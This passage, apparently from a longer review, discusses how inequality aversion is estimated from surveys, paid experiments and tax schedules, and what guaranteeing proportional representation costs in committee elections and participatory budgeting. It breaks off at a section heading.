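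The estimate also depends on choices made in the analysis. Treating the fixed value of 100 as if respondents had chosen it lowers the estimate to 0.39, and using the mean instead of the median raises it to 0.62. People who rated their own lives 10 had an ε of 0.14, compared with around 0.5 for those who gave a rating of 7 or below. Younger people were more averse to inequality than older people, and people with high incomes were slightly more averse than people with low incomes.

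### Why the method changes the number

For incomes, estimates of ε depend heavily on how researchers ask. In one common design, respondents say whether they would take money from a richer person to give part of it to a poorer one. Economists call this the leaky bucket because the rest of the money is lost in the transfer. According to Layard and Oparina, this method usually gives an ε between 0.1 and 0.5, while asking respondents to choose between two imaginary societies, one with a higher average income and the other with less inequality, gives values from 1 to over 3. Layard and Oparina cite the same study, by Pirttilä and Uusitalo, for both ranges, which suggests that the estimate depends on the question as well as on who answers it.

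The difference is large in practice. Suppose an official takes £100 from someone with an income of £60,000 to give to someone with an income of £20,000. With an ε of 0.25, the transfer is worthwhile if at least £76 reaches the poorer person, whereas with an ε of 2, £11 is enough.

One plausible explanation is that respondents in the leaky bucket exercise have to take something away from a particular person, which many people dislike doing even when they would prefer the more equal result. When they compare imaginary societies, nobody loses anything they already had. Comparing whole societies is also harder, since respondents have to take in two complete distributions at once.

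Questions about gambles also give high values of ε for life satisfaction. Layard and Oparina describe a survey by Cooper and colleagues, who asked 300 UK adults to choose between a certain level of life satisfaction and a gamble between a higher and a lower one. Their answers imply that moving a person from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2% and 12% as much as moving a person from 2 to 4, depending on how the answers are combined. In a power mean, that corresponds to an ε between roughly 1.8 and 3.3. In the direct survey, the figure was more than 50%.

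Choices between gambles also reflect how cautious people are about risk. A researcher who prefers one of these methods therefore takes a side, intentionally or not, in the dispute between Harsanyi and Sen over whether such choices measure wellbeing.

### Transfers that people reject

Every ε above zero satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle on transfers from richer to poorer people. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) notes that economists have closely tied this principle to the idea of inequality aversion.

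In *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested the principle in an online experiment with a representative sample of the French population. Up to 60% of respondents rejected such transfers, though the 2025 journal version puts the figure at up to 50%. Three other kinds of transfer won more approval, especially those that promoted solidarity among lower-income recipients.

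Respondents can have sensible reasons to reject a standard transfer. Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 20 and 30, and 2 units move from the richest to the middle person, leaving incomes of 10, 22 and 28. The top two are now closer together, but the poorest person has gained nothing and is further behind the middle person. A respondent might reject this transfer but approve one from the richest person to the poorest.

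No value of ε fits both answers. Both transfers are improvements if ε is above zero, harmful if it is below zero, and neutral if it is exactly zero. In a power mean, whether a transfer is good can't depend on the income of somebody who isn't part of it, but this respondent thinks it does. The mismatch therefore doesn't come from using only one parameter to describe the strength of the respondent's aversion.

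Aymeric and Magdalou compared utilitarian social welfare functions with extended Gini functions, which weight people by their position in the income distribution. The Gini functions matched people's answers better. But a Gini function whose weights fall steadily from the poorest person to the richest also counts every standard transfer as an improvement, so it can't explain why people rejected some of these transfers either.

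An analyst can still fit an ε to such answers. If half the respondents approve a transfer and half reject it, the result may be a small positive ε that describes neither half. Low estimates from leaky-bucket questions could partly reflect such mixtures. Before reporting an ε, researchers should check how many people give answers consistent with some value of ε.

### Health, income and life satisfaction are different scales

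The weight that ε gives to a gain for the worse-off depends on the ratio between the two levels being compared. So although the English estimate for health (10.95) is more than twenty times the British estimate for life satisfaction (0.48), this doesn't mean that people care twenty times as much about inequality in health. In the health survey the ratio was 74/62, or 1.19, so it takes an ε of 10.95 to produce a weight of about 6.9. Life satisfaction levels of 9 and 3 have a ratio of 3, and with the same ε a gain to the person at 3 would count for about 168,000 times as much as a gain to the person at 9. An ε of 0.48 applied to the health levels would give a weight of only 1.09.

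Where we put zero matters just as much. If we count only healthy years after the age of 50, because almost everyone reaches that age, the starting levels become 24 and 12 instead of 74 and 62. The same choices by the median English respondent then imply an ε of about 3.3. It isn't obvious that a judgement about fairness between people who will live into their sixties and seventies should count years from birth, even though birth is the natural zero.

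The three quantities also measure different things. The health surveys compare averages for millions of people, although health varies widely within each group. Incomes are amounts of money, so an ε for income also reflects the curvature of utility. Life satisfaction is the closest of the three to utility as defined here, if the steps from 0 to 10 are evenly spaced and mean the same to everyone. Layard and Oparina cite some evidence for even spacing and acknowledge that comparisons between people are imperfect.

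A health ministry using these results would do better to adopt a weight from a survey with starting levels similar to its own than to transfer an ε from elsewhere. Far fewer studies estimate ε for utility itself. The direct questions about life satisfaction give about 0.5 and the gambles give 2 to 3, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least four even for one quantity in one country.

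## What real choices reveal: paid experiments and tax systems

Nobody gains or loses from survey answers, so researchers have also studied the trade-off in experiments that pay real money and in the taxes that governments collect.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's income

Harsanyi and Rawls each reasoned about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, put students behind one and paid them according to the result. Groups of five, at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, had to agree on a rule for distributing incomes before any member knew which income they would get. A handbook described four rules:

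- Make the lowest income as high as possible (Rawls's principle).
- Make the average income as high as possible (Harsanyi's).
- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between richest and poorest.

A group that wanted a minimum or a limit had to name the amount, and any member could propose a different rule. The handbook illustrated the rules with this menu of yearly household incomes. The last column shows the average income if the five income classes are equally large.

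| Distribution | Lowest class | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Distribution 4 is best under Rawls's principle, and distribution 1 has the highest average. Guaranteeing a minimum of $13,000 leads to distribution 3, and limiting the gap to $15,000 leads to distribution 2.

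In the basic version, the students passed a test on the rules, made four practice choices for money and then talked until everyone agreed to stop, which took about 25 minutes on average. They voted by secret ballot, and a rule needed all five votes. The experimenters then drew a distribution that fitted the rule and assigned each student to an income class at random. If the group couldn't agree, the experimenters drew from all the distributions.

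Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 (78%) chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose Rawls's principle. Every group that had to agree unanimously did so, except for seven in Warsaw, where the experimenters cut off discussion after five minutes. In the transcripts, students weighed hunger against the incentive to work. One student said, "I don't want to see people starve to death", but did not want their own income limited either.

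The veil brought the groups close to consensus on the form of the rule, but left the amount of the minimum, and so the size of the trade-off, about as disputed as before. Their minimums ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with a median of $12,000. The Polish groups set theirs at nearly $20,000 on average, compared with $10,000 to $11,000 in North America. Students' backgrounds didn't predict which rule a group chose, but location and general attitudes to redistribution together explained 57% of the variation in the minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe the amount as the outcome of bargaining.

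A guaranteed minimum is a constraint and doesn't correspond to any one value of ε. Above the minimum, these groups cared only about the average. If we treat the incomes in the menu as utilities, distribution 3 is also the best option for every ε between about 0.6 and 6, so we would learn little about a group's ε if it chose that distribution.

The result is also weaker evidence against Harsanyi than it looks, because he expected people to maximise average utility, while the rule representing his view maximised average income. People who gain less utility from each extra dollar as they grow richer could want a minimum income in order to maximise average utility. Frohlich and Oppenheimer cite a theoretical result by Roger Howe and John Roemer that moderately cautious people behind the veil would choose the rule with a minimum. The experiment is stronger evidence against Rawls's prediction,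 because the students could have chosen his principle and almost never did.

### Whether a few dollars can test a theory about whole lives

In the practice rounds, $10,000 of yearly income was worth one dollar. At that rate, the worst-off person in distribution 4 would get 30 cents more than the worst-off person in distribution 1. Rawls wanted people to guard against the worst position because they might find it intolerable, but a loss of 30 cents is easy to tolerate. The students may have ignored his principle only because they had so little to lose.

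Frohlich and Oppenheimer anticipated this objection and ran versions meant to make the worst outcome more alarming. In some, they lowered the bottom incomes in the practice rounds and raised the top ones. In others, they credited each student with $40 before the group's decision and presented the outcomes as deductions from it, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Both changes should have made Rawls's principle more attractive, but only one group across all the versions chose it. The guaranteed minimum didn't rise either. In Maryland it averaged $12,125 in four groups with ordinary practice rounds and $9,770 in six groups with the wider spread of incomes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

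This reply shows that the preference for a minimum doesn't depend on one design. It provides weaker evidence about its amount, because each version in these comparisons had only three to seven groups, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Even $40 is also a small sum. People choosing for their own working lives might insist on a higher minimum, but no laboratory could afford to test this with stakes that large.

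Small stakes may even have helped in one respect, because students who argued about hunger, crime and the incentive to study were evidently thinking about the society they would want to live in and hardly at all about their fee. But that makes their choices more like well-considered survey answers than bets.

### Outsiders who divide other people's money

Behind a veil of ignorance, a cautious person and a fair-minded person may choose the same rule, so we can't tell them apart by their choice. Spectator experiments avoid this problem. An outsider who knows how well off other people are, and has nothing to gain, divides real money between them. The outsider takes no risk, so caution about their own prospects can't affect the decision.

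Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, used this design to estimate the welfare weights of the American public. They recruited 1,965 people in December 2021 and another 1,992 a year later. In the basic version, each spectator saw six pairs of real people and their yearly incomes after taxes and benefits, which ranged from $8,000 to $500,000. Each person in a pair started with a $1,500 bonus, and the spectator decided how much of the richer person's bonus to move to the poorer one.

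For example, a spectator might find these two transfers equally good:

- Take $500 from the richer person and give $500 to the poorer one.
- Take $1,375 from the richer person and give $625 to the poorer one.

The larger transfer costs the richer person another $875 and gives the poorer person another $125. So to this spectator, a dollar for the richer person is worth one seventh (125/875) as much as a dollar for the poorer person. Capozza and Srinivasan found each spectator's point of indifference by asking four questions per pair, choosing each question based on the previous answer. They then fitted a curve in which the welfare weight is proportional to income^(−ε).

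The average ε across all versions of the experiment was 0.34. At that value, a dollar for someone with twice the income counts for about 79 cents (2^−0.34). The paper gives 66 cents, apparently by treating a 100% rise in income as a 34% fall in the weight. The 0.34 estimate is within the 0.1 to 0.5 range that Layard and Oparina report for leaky-bucket surveys.

About 65% of spectators gave more weight to poorer people and 35% to richer ones. Capozza and Srinivasan suggest that some of those who favoured richer people are libertarians who want to undo part of the redistribution that taxes achieve. Republicans' ε was 0.24 lower than other spectators', and people with above-median incomes had an ε 0.16 lower than people below the median. But even Republicans favoured the poorer person on average.

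Since spectators saw incomes after taxes and benefits, an ε above zero means they would redistribute more than the United States does now. In the second wave, after weighting the sample to match the population, 67% also said in an ordinary survey question that they wanted more redistribution from high earners to people on low and middle incomes. Spectators' weights predicted their answers to that question about as well as their party did.

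### How much the number depends on the design

Capozza and Srinivasan ran eight versions of the experiment, and ε varied widely between them:

| Version | ε over incomes |
|---|---|
| Take from the richer person, everyone compared with someone on $70,000 (2021) | 0.37 |
| The same, but described as gains for both people | 0.51 |
| Take from the richer person, everyone compared with someone on $500,000 | 0.10 |
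| The same, but described as gains for both people | 0.14 |
| The first version again (2022) | 0.53 |
| The same, but with imaginary people and money | 0.76 |
| Spectators see income brackets instead of exact incomes | 0.07 |
| The same, but the spectator might be one of the people paid | 0.46 |

When the choices were purely hypothetical, ε rose from 0.53 to 0.76, which is a reason to suspect that hypothetical surveys overstate how much people would redistribute. The gap might have been wider if the real choices had been more likely to take effect. Capozza and Srinivasan carried out only one decision by one randomly selected spectator, so each spectator had only a slim chance of affecting anyone.

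Describing the same outcomes as gains raised ε from 0.37 to 0.51, probably because people dislike taking away money that someone already has. The much lower values in the comparisons with $500,000 are partly an artefact of the method, which limits how far apart any two people's weights can be. When everyone is compared with the richest person, a spectator who always favours the poorer one ends up giving the six others equal weights. This doesn't explain the fall to 0.07 when spectators saw income brackets, because that version kept the middle-income person as the reference.

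Capozza and Srinivasan base their main conclusions on the median spectator in three versions, whose ε values in the table (0.37, 0.51 and 0.53) lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The selection is reasonable because all three versions used real money, exact incomes and a reference person in the middle, but a different selection would have given a lower range.

Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) have registered a plan, under the same title, for a next experiment that addresses several of these problems. They plan to ask 2,000 Americans the same questions twice, four weeks apart. They will randomly vary the first question to see whether it anchors later answers, and will make some spectators confirm which final incomes they want before continuing. If people's weights change a good deal within a month, the average may still be useful, but it will be hard to treat any individual's ε as a settled conviction.

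Like the survey estimates for income, these values of ε combine priority for the worse off with the greater benefit of a dollar to a poorer person. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, separates these two parts of a welfare weight and concludes that every way of estimating them rests on strong assumptions, so analysts have to choose weights by judgement. Paying spectators makes their answers more serious but does not separate the two parts.

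### Goods that people want everyone to have

The experiments so far concern only how well off people end up. Judging outcomes solely by the utility people get from them is called welfarism, and every social welfare function discussed so far is welfarist. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin (2024), in *Preferences for Rights*, tested whether spectators judge that way by asking 1,800 people to allocate goods to low-income residents of Memphis, Tennessee. The goods were lawyers and health care, which politicians often call rights, and bus tickets and YMCA memberships, which served as a neutral comparison.

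In the first experiment, a lottery had already awarded a good to one of two people, and spectators knew nothing that distinguished them. The experimenters would rerun the lottery unless the spectator paid to prevent it. Neither person knew the first result, so neither would feel a loss if it changed. Someone who cares only about the recipients' utility has no reason to pay, because a second lottery is as good as the first. Yet 46% paid when the prize was a bus ticket or a membership, and 53% paid when it was a lawyer or health care. Roughly half the spectators acted as if the first result should stand, which bears on the old dispute about whether fairness would require endless coin tosses.

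In the second experiment, on freedom of choice, spectators could give someone cash or pay extra to let that person choose between the cash and the good. Caspi and colleagues found that among spectators who were at least 90% sure the person would take the cash, 39% still paid for the choice when the good was a bus ticket or membership, and 55% did when it was a lawyer or health care. Among all spectators in the lawyer and health care cases, 73% paid in at least one of the two experiments.

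These percentages are probably too high, because a careless spectator who pays anything counts as rejecting welfarism. But carelessness should raise the percentages for both kinds of good about equally, so the differences between them, about 8 percentage points in the lottery and 16 in the choice experiment, are more trustworthy. The health care decisions were all hypothetical, although Caspi and colleagues tested whether this changed people's behaviour and ruled out even small differences.

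These preferences affect who gets help. In a further task, spectators chose between providing the good to all ten recipients, who had different incomes, and giving those with lower incomes the good plus some cash. Spectators were 64% more likely to choose universal provision for lawyers and health care than for the neutral goods or for cash. Their behaviour in the first two experiments accounts for more than half of that difference.

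Spectators who provide lawyers to everyone, including people who need them less, may simply think that everyone should have access to a lawyer, and may still strongly favour the poor when they divide money. An analyst who tried to infer ε from their decisions about lawyers would mistake that belief for a weak concern for the worst off. No value of ε can express the belief, or the requirement that each half of an electorate decide half the seats.

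Higher stakes made the effect stronger. In a follow-up with 6,000 new spectators, people paid 78% to 124% more to preserve the lottery result when the lawyers were more effective, and 16% more when the recipients were needier. People seem to act on at least this kind of moral concern even when a lot depends on it.

Economists can keep the welfarist framework by counting spectators' satisfaction as part of their utility. Caspi and colleagues prove that a welfarist social welfare function can then reproduce a non-welfarist one. But this changes whose interests decide the outcome. For example, a tenant would get a lawyer partly because other people like living in a society that provides tenants with lawyers.

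### Working backwards from a tax schedule

Governments divide far more money than any experiment. An economist designing a tax schedule normally starts with welfare weights, estimates how people respond to taxes and calculates the best schedule. The inverse-optimum method reverses this by assuming that the existing schedule is the best available and solving for the weights that would make it so.

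As an example of the method, suppose a country's top tax rate is 40% on income above $500,000, and people in that bracket earn $1.5 million on average.

1. **Consider a small change.** The government raises the top rate from 40% to 41%.
2. **Work out the extra tax if nobody reacted.** Each top earner has $1 million above the threshold and pays another 1% of it, or $10,000.
3. **Subtract the cost of people's reactions.** Top earners now keep 59 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, which is 1.67% less. The elasticity of taxable income is the percentage by which people's reported income falls when the share they keep falls by 1%. If it is 0.25, which Capozza and Srinivasan call a mid-range estimate, each top earner reports $6,250 less. The government loses 40% of that, or $2,500, and so gains $7,500 in all.
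4. **Set the harm equal to the good.** The change leaves each top earner $10,000 worse off. (They also give up some earnings, but they were almost indifferent about earning that last bit of income.) If 40% is the best rate, a tiny increase must do exactly as much harm as good. So $10,000 in a top earner's hands is worth $7,500 in the government's, and a top earner's welfare weight is 0.75 relative to public money.

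In symbols, with t for the tax rate, η for the elasticity and a for the average income in the bracket divided by the amount above the threshold (here 1.5), the weight is

g = 1 − a × η × t/(1 − t)

Similar calculations for every other income level give a complete set of weights.

The implied weight depends heavily on the elasticity. If η is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the same 40% rate implies a weight of 0.5 on top earners. The weight is zero if η is 1 and negative if η is higher, as if the government would pay to make top earners worse off. A more natural explanation is that the government has mistakenly set the rate too high and would collect more revenue by lowering it. The method rules out this explanation because it assumes that the government has made no mistakes.

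### Whether the weights are values or prices

In *Efficient Welfare Weights*, Hendren (2014) applied this reasoning to all US income tax returns from 2012. He estimated that a gain to the poor should count about 1.5 to 2 times as much as an equal gain to the rich.

In Hendren's account, the weight on a group is what it costs the government to make people at that income level one dollar better off, so he doesn't need to interpret the weights as anyone's moral values. If top earners respond to lower taxes by earning more, making them a dollar better off costs less than a dollar (75 cents in the example above). A dollar for the poor costs more than a dollar if some people with slightly higher incomes earn less to qualify for it.

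Suppose that giving a dollar to a poor household costs the government $1.20, and giving a dollar to a top earner costs it $0.75. If a new project would bring each poor household a dollar of benefit, the government could build it and cut its payments to those households by a dollar each. They would be no worse off, and the government would save $1.20 per household, enough to make top earners $1.60 better off (1.20/0.75). A dollar of benefit for the poor should therefore count 1.6 times as much as a dollar for the rich, even to someone who only wants to know which project creates more value.

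This extends a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed around 1940, under which a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers. The usual version assumes that compensation is free, so analysts add up everyone's gains in money. In the 2019 version of the paper, Hendren contrasts his weights with this unweighted sum, which leaves out how taxes change what people earn. He argues that even someone who dislikes the shape of the current tax schedule should use his weights to measure efficiency.

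That is a good reason to use the weights in evaluating projects, but it also limits what we can learn from them about fairness. On this reading, the ratio of 1.5 to 2 measures the cost of moving money between rich and poor, which could be the same in a society that cares nothing about inequality as in one that cares a great deal.

Other economists interpret the weights as society's judgement about who deserves more. Benjamin Lockwood and Matthew Weinzierl examined that interpretation in 2016 by inferring weights from US tax policy between 1979 and 2010. They concluded that the results either undermine using such weights to guide policy or cast doubt on assumptions economists routinely make when evaluating welfare.

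Changes in tax rates over time are a problem for this interpretation. If a government cuts its top rate from 50% to 35% while η stays at 0.25 and a at 1.5, the inferred weight on top earners rises from 0.63 to 0.80. Voters may have become more sympathetic to top earners, but it may also be that officials came to believe high taxes discourage work, or that a new party rewarded its donors. The method attributes the whole rise to values in every case. Capozza and Srinivasan add that taxes may lag behind public opinion, so that the weights describe what people wanted years earlier.

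Hendren's interpretation avoids most of this difficulty, since a price can change without anyone's values changing. It too needs an accurate elasticity, however, and tax schedules are evidence of how a society wants to trade fairness against efficiency only under the other interpretation, which Lockwood and Weinzierl's results call into question.

### Why US taxes redistribute less than the public would

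Capozza and Srinivasan compared their spectators' weights with those Hendren inferred from the income tax. They also inferred weights from cash and in-kind benefits. If a programme brings its recipients little for each dollar it costs the government, a government that keeps it must value those recipients highly. The last column below shows how much a dollar for someone with an income of $8,000 counts relative to a dollar for someone with an income of $500,000.

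| Source of the weights | ε over incomes | Relative weight on the poorer person |
|---|---|---|
| US income tax | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| US benefit programmes | 0.27 | 3.1 |
| US public, low estimate | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| US public, high estimate | 0.6 | 12 |
| Common assumption in tax research | 1 | 62.5 |

The public's ε is three to six times the ε implied by the income tax, though the low estimate is almost the same as the ε implied by benefit programmes. Capozza and Srinivasan calculate that the best tax schedule would have an average marginal rate of 41% to 53% under the public's weights, and 62% under the weights that tax researchers commonly assume. The current average is 28%.

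Part of the gap may come from the experiment. Spectators who saw income brackets had an ε of 0.07, slightly below the income tax figure. If that version measured people's views best, there would be no gap to explain. But it was one of eight versions, and the average across all eight is still more than three times the income tax figure.

If the gap is real, political influence is one possible cause. High earners have a lower ε than other people, so a government that listens mainly to them will redistribute less. Capozza and Srinivasan first checked whether politicians might be following registered voters instead of the whole population, but the median ε was 0.45 in both groups. They then calculated how much influence each tenth of the income distribution would need for the public's weights to come as close as possible to those in the tax system. The richest tenth needed far more than the others,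 and giving them that influence closed 44% to 58% of the gap. Unequal influence could therefore explain about half of the gap, but this isn't independent evidence that it does, because they chose the amounts of influence to fit the gap.

Politicians may also hold different beliefs about how people behave. In the earlier example, a politician who puts a weight of 0.5 on top earners and believes that η is 0.5 will choose a top rate of 40%. An economist who believes that η is 0.25 will infer a weight of 0.75 from the same rate. Their disagreement about η then appears as a difference in values. Such beliefs also affect the public's weights to some extent, even though the experiment presented the transfers without mentioning the government. Spectators who thought that higher taxes on the rich would hurt the economy gave less weight to the poor.

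Finally, people may support more redistribution in an experiment than they would vote for. Capozza and Srinivasan had spectators move money directly from one person to another, deliberately leaving the government out. A voter who would give more to a poor family may doubt that the money from a tax increase would reach them, or may object to the government taking money that someone has earned. Self-interest is a less promising explanation, at least for ordinary voters, because spectators' ε rose from 0.07 to 0.46 when they had a chance of being paid themselves, which would widen the gap.

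Researchers could test these explanations against each other. To test whether beliefs about behaviour explain the gap, they could ask legislators and tax officials how strongly they think people respond to taxes, then recalculate the weights with those answers. If the gap closes, the disagreement was about how people respond to taxes. To test for distrust of government, they could have the same spectators divide money between the same people twice, once directly and once through the tax authority, and then vote on complete tax schedules. If ε falls only when the authority handles the money, that would point to distrust. Political influence is harder to test in a laboratory, but if it explains the gap, taxes should move towards the public's weights after a reform that makes wealthy donors less powerful.

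The right ε for learning a group objective depends on which explanation is correct. If wealthy people have captured tax policy, the low ε in the tax schedule reflects their priorities, and the experiments are a better guide to everyone else's. If politicians expect people to react more strongly to taxes, correcting the assumed elasticity would recover the values they act on. If voters distrust the government, the ε from direct transfers may describe their values correctly but predict their votes badly.

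## What guaranteeing representation costs, in proofs and in city budget votes

An ε estimated from taxes or surveys can't determine how many seats a minority should get, because utilities alone don't show who agrees with whom. Researchers who study voting rules therefore treat representation as a separate constraint and ask how much total utility a group gives up by meeting it. Cities that let residents vote on public spending have since provided real ballots for checking the answers.

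### Sixty voters against forty

The proofs mostly concern electing a committee by approval voting, as in Peters and Skowron's two elections. A voter's utility is the number of winners they approve, so total utility is the number of approvals the winners receive. Like Borda scores, this measure ignores how strongly people feel.

Suppose 100 voters fill five seats. Sixty of them approve everyone on one list, the other forty approve everyone on a second list, and each list has at least five names. Electing the most approved candidates gives the majority all five seats. Each seat that moves to the minority lowers the total number of approvals by 20, because 40 voters approve of the winner instead of 60.

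| Seats (majority, minority) | Total approvals | Voters with no winner they approve | Score under Thiele's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 300 | 40 | 137 |
| 4, 1 | 280 | 0 | 165 |
| 3, 2 | 260 | 0 | 170 |
| 2, 3 | 240 | 0 | 163 |

Justified representation is a minimum guarantee that Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed in 2017. With n voters and k seats, a group of n/k voters, here 20, is large enough to deserve a seat. If all members of a group at least that large approve the same candidate, at least one of them must approve a winner. Giving the minority one seat is enough to meet this condition, and it reduces total approvals by 20 out of 300, or about 7%.

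The guarantee is weak, because a minority of exactly 20 would lose its claim to a seat if just one member also approved a winner from the majority's list, even if the other 19 approved no winner. Extended justified representation guarantees more to larger groups. If a group is big enough for two seats and agrees on at least two candidates, at least one member must approve two winners, and likewise for three or more. The minority of 40 then gets two seats, and the number of approvals given up doubles to 40.

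Thiele's rule reaches the same division without an explicit constraint. It counts a voter's first approved winner as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, then adds up the scores of all voters. Because each voter's score grows roughly like a logarithm, the rule behaves much like Nash welfare (ε = 1), which also splits the seats three to two.

Raising ε further doesn't improve representation. If voters split 80 to 20 over a five-seat committee, maximizing Nash welfare gives the majority's list four seats and the minority's list one, which is proportional. With ε = 2, the minority gets two seats, because a higher ε gives more weight to worse-off voters, and voters who approve one winner are worse off than voters who approve four. That division is more equal between individuals, but it gives a fifth of the voters two fifths of the seats.

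### How large the loss can get

*A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2018) constructs an election in which guaranteeing representation greatly reduces the total number of approvals. There are 25 seats and 25 voters. Five voters approve the same 25 candidates, and each of the other 20 approves a single candidate whom nobody else approves. Electing the 25 shared candidates produces 5 × 25 = 125 approvals. But each of the other 20 voters is one twenty-fifth of the electorate and so deserves a seat. Their candidates fill 20 seats and receive 20 approvals, and shared candidates fill the remaining five seats and receive 25. The total drops to 45, or 36% of the maximum.

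For k seats, the same construction shows that no proportional rule can guarantee more than

2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k

of the highest possible total, where ⌊√k⌋ is the square root of k rounded down. The limit is 36% for 25 seats and 19% for 100. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Justified Representation*, prove that it can't get much worse than this. In large committees, some choice of winners always provides justified representation and keeps about 2/√k of the best total.

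These percentages overstate the loss for someone who cares about fairness. In the example, all 125 approvals for the most approved committee come from a fifth of the voters, and the rest get nothing. If we treat approvals as utilities, the proportional committee scores higher whenever inequality aversion, ε, is above about 0.42. So an official with only moderate inequality aversion would choose it even if they didn't care about representation.

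Losses were also far smaller in simulations. Elkind and colleagues generated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, in which each voter approved about ten candidates on average. When voters and candidates were placed at random along a line and voters approved nearby candidates, requiring justified representation reduced total approvals by about 4%. The loss was about 1.5% when they used a square instead of a line, and there was none when approvals were purely random. These figures are for the best committee that meets the requirement, found by exact optimisation, so a simpler voting rule could lose more.

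Stronger guarantees can also conflict with the aim of giving as many voters as possible a winner they approve. Suppose 20 voters fill ten seats. Ten of them approve the same five candidates, and each of the other ten approves a single, different candidate. Extended justified representation requires electing all five of the first group's candidates. That leaves five seats for the other voters, so 15 voters have a winner they approve. Giving the first group one seat and the others nine would raise that number to 19. A group that wants representation therefore still has to decide whether giving a large faction its full share matters more than giving more voters at least one winner they approve.

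### Groups that decide again and again

A group that makes many decisions can let its members take turns getting their way. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) studies groups that choose one option in each of many rounds, when everyone's approvals are known in advance.

In one example, 100 voters have tastes that never change. Ten share a favourite option, and each of the other 90 has a favourite that nobody else approves. Always choosing the shared favourite yields ten approvals per round, but the other 90 voters never get their way. Justified representation requires each of those 90 to get their way at least once. Stronger versions entitle each of them to one round in every hundred.

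| Rounds | Highest total | Total if everyone gets at least one round | Total if everyone gets a proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 190 (19%) |
| 200 | 2,000 | 1,190 (60%) | 380 (19%) |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,190 (92%) | 1,900 (19%) |

Teh proves that this pattern is general. With n voters and ℓ rounds, where ℓ is at least n, justified representation reduces the highest total by at most a factor of

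ℓ / (ℓ − n + 2√n − 1)

which approaches 1 as the rounds come to outnumber the voters. The proof sets aside n rounds to satisfy each voter once and uses all the others to please as many people as possible. For the stronger guarantees, the worst-case loss can still grow with √n even when there are many times more rounds than voters.

The loss from guaranteeing justified representation becomes small over time because the guarantee is so weak. In the last row of the table, an isolated voter gets one favourable decision in a thousand. People who think a tenth of the group should control a tenth of the decisions can't expect the loss to shrink this way.

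### How the Method of Equal Shares works

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects for part of a public budget and vote on which ones to fund. Most cities use a greedy rule, which considers projects in order of popularity and funds each one that still fits the budget. If 60% of voters want only infrastructure projects and 40% want only leisure projects, infrastructure can take the whole budget.

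Peters and Skowron introduced an alternative in 2020 called the Method of Equal Shares:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. For each project, check whether its supporters have enough money between them to pay for it. If they do, split the cost as evenly as possible, with anyone who runs short paying whatever they have left.
3. Fund the project that charges its supporters least per unit of utility, and deduct their payments.
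4. Repeat until no project's supporters can afford it.

*Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (Baychkov, Brill and Peters, 2025) gives an example with ten voters, here called a to j, and a budget of 100.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| 2 | 60 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 3 | 40 | a, b, c, g |
| 4 | 20 | f, g, h |
| 5 | 20 | i, j |

The greedy rule funds project 1, skips projects 2 and 3 because they no longer fit, and funds project 4.

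Under the Method of Equal Shares, everyone starts with 10. The six supporters of project 1 have 60 between them, but it costs 65. The five supporters of project 2 have 50, but it costs 60. The supporters of project 3 can just afford it at 10 each. If a voter's utility is the amount spent on projects they approve, they pay 0.25 per unit of utility. Supporters would pay 0.33 per unit for project 4 and 0.5 for project 5, so the method funds project 3 first. Voter g now has nothing left, but f and h can still pay 10 each for project 4, and i and j can pay 10 each for project 5. Voters d and e keep their money because the only projects they like are too expensive.

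| Projects funded | Total utility, counting money spent | Total utility, counting projects | Voters with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (greedy rule) | 450 | 9 | i, j |
| 3, 4 and 5 (Method of Equal Shares) | 260 | 9 | d, e |
| 2 and 3 (highest total by money) | 460 | 9 | f, h, i, j |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 400 | 10 | None |

Whether guaranteeing representation reduced utility here depends on how we measure utility. The Method of Equal Shares scores 190 lower than the greedy rule if we count the money spent on projects that voters approve, but no lower if we count the projects themselves. Researchers use both measures, and we can't tell from approval ballots which is closer to what residents feel.

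The last row shows that some of the loss comes from the method and not from representation. Projects 2, 4 and 5 cost exactly 100 and leave nobody out. They are also proportional in the sense of extended justified representation: if a group's equal shares would pay for a project its members agree on, then either the project is funded or some member already has at least as much spending on projects they approve. Yet their total is 400, far above 260. Such combinations are easy to find among five projects, but Elkind and colleagues prove that finding the best representative outcome is computationally hard in general, even in committee elections. Baychkov and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no proportional rule can guarantee a substantially better total than the Method of Equal Shares.

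The method's practical drawback is that it often stops early. In one committee election in *Completing Priceable Committees* (Brill and Peters, 2023), it fills only nine of twelve seats. Cities therefore need a second step, such as spending the remainder greedily or gradually raising everyone's share until the winning projects nearly use up the real budget.

### What 313 real votes show

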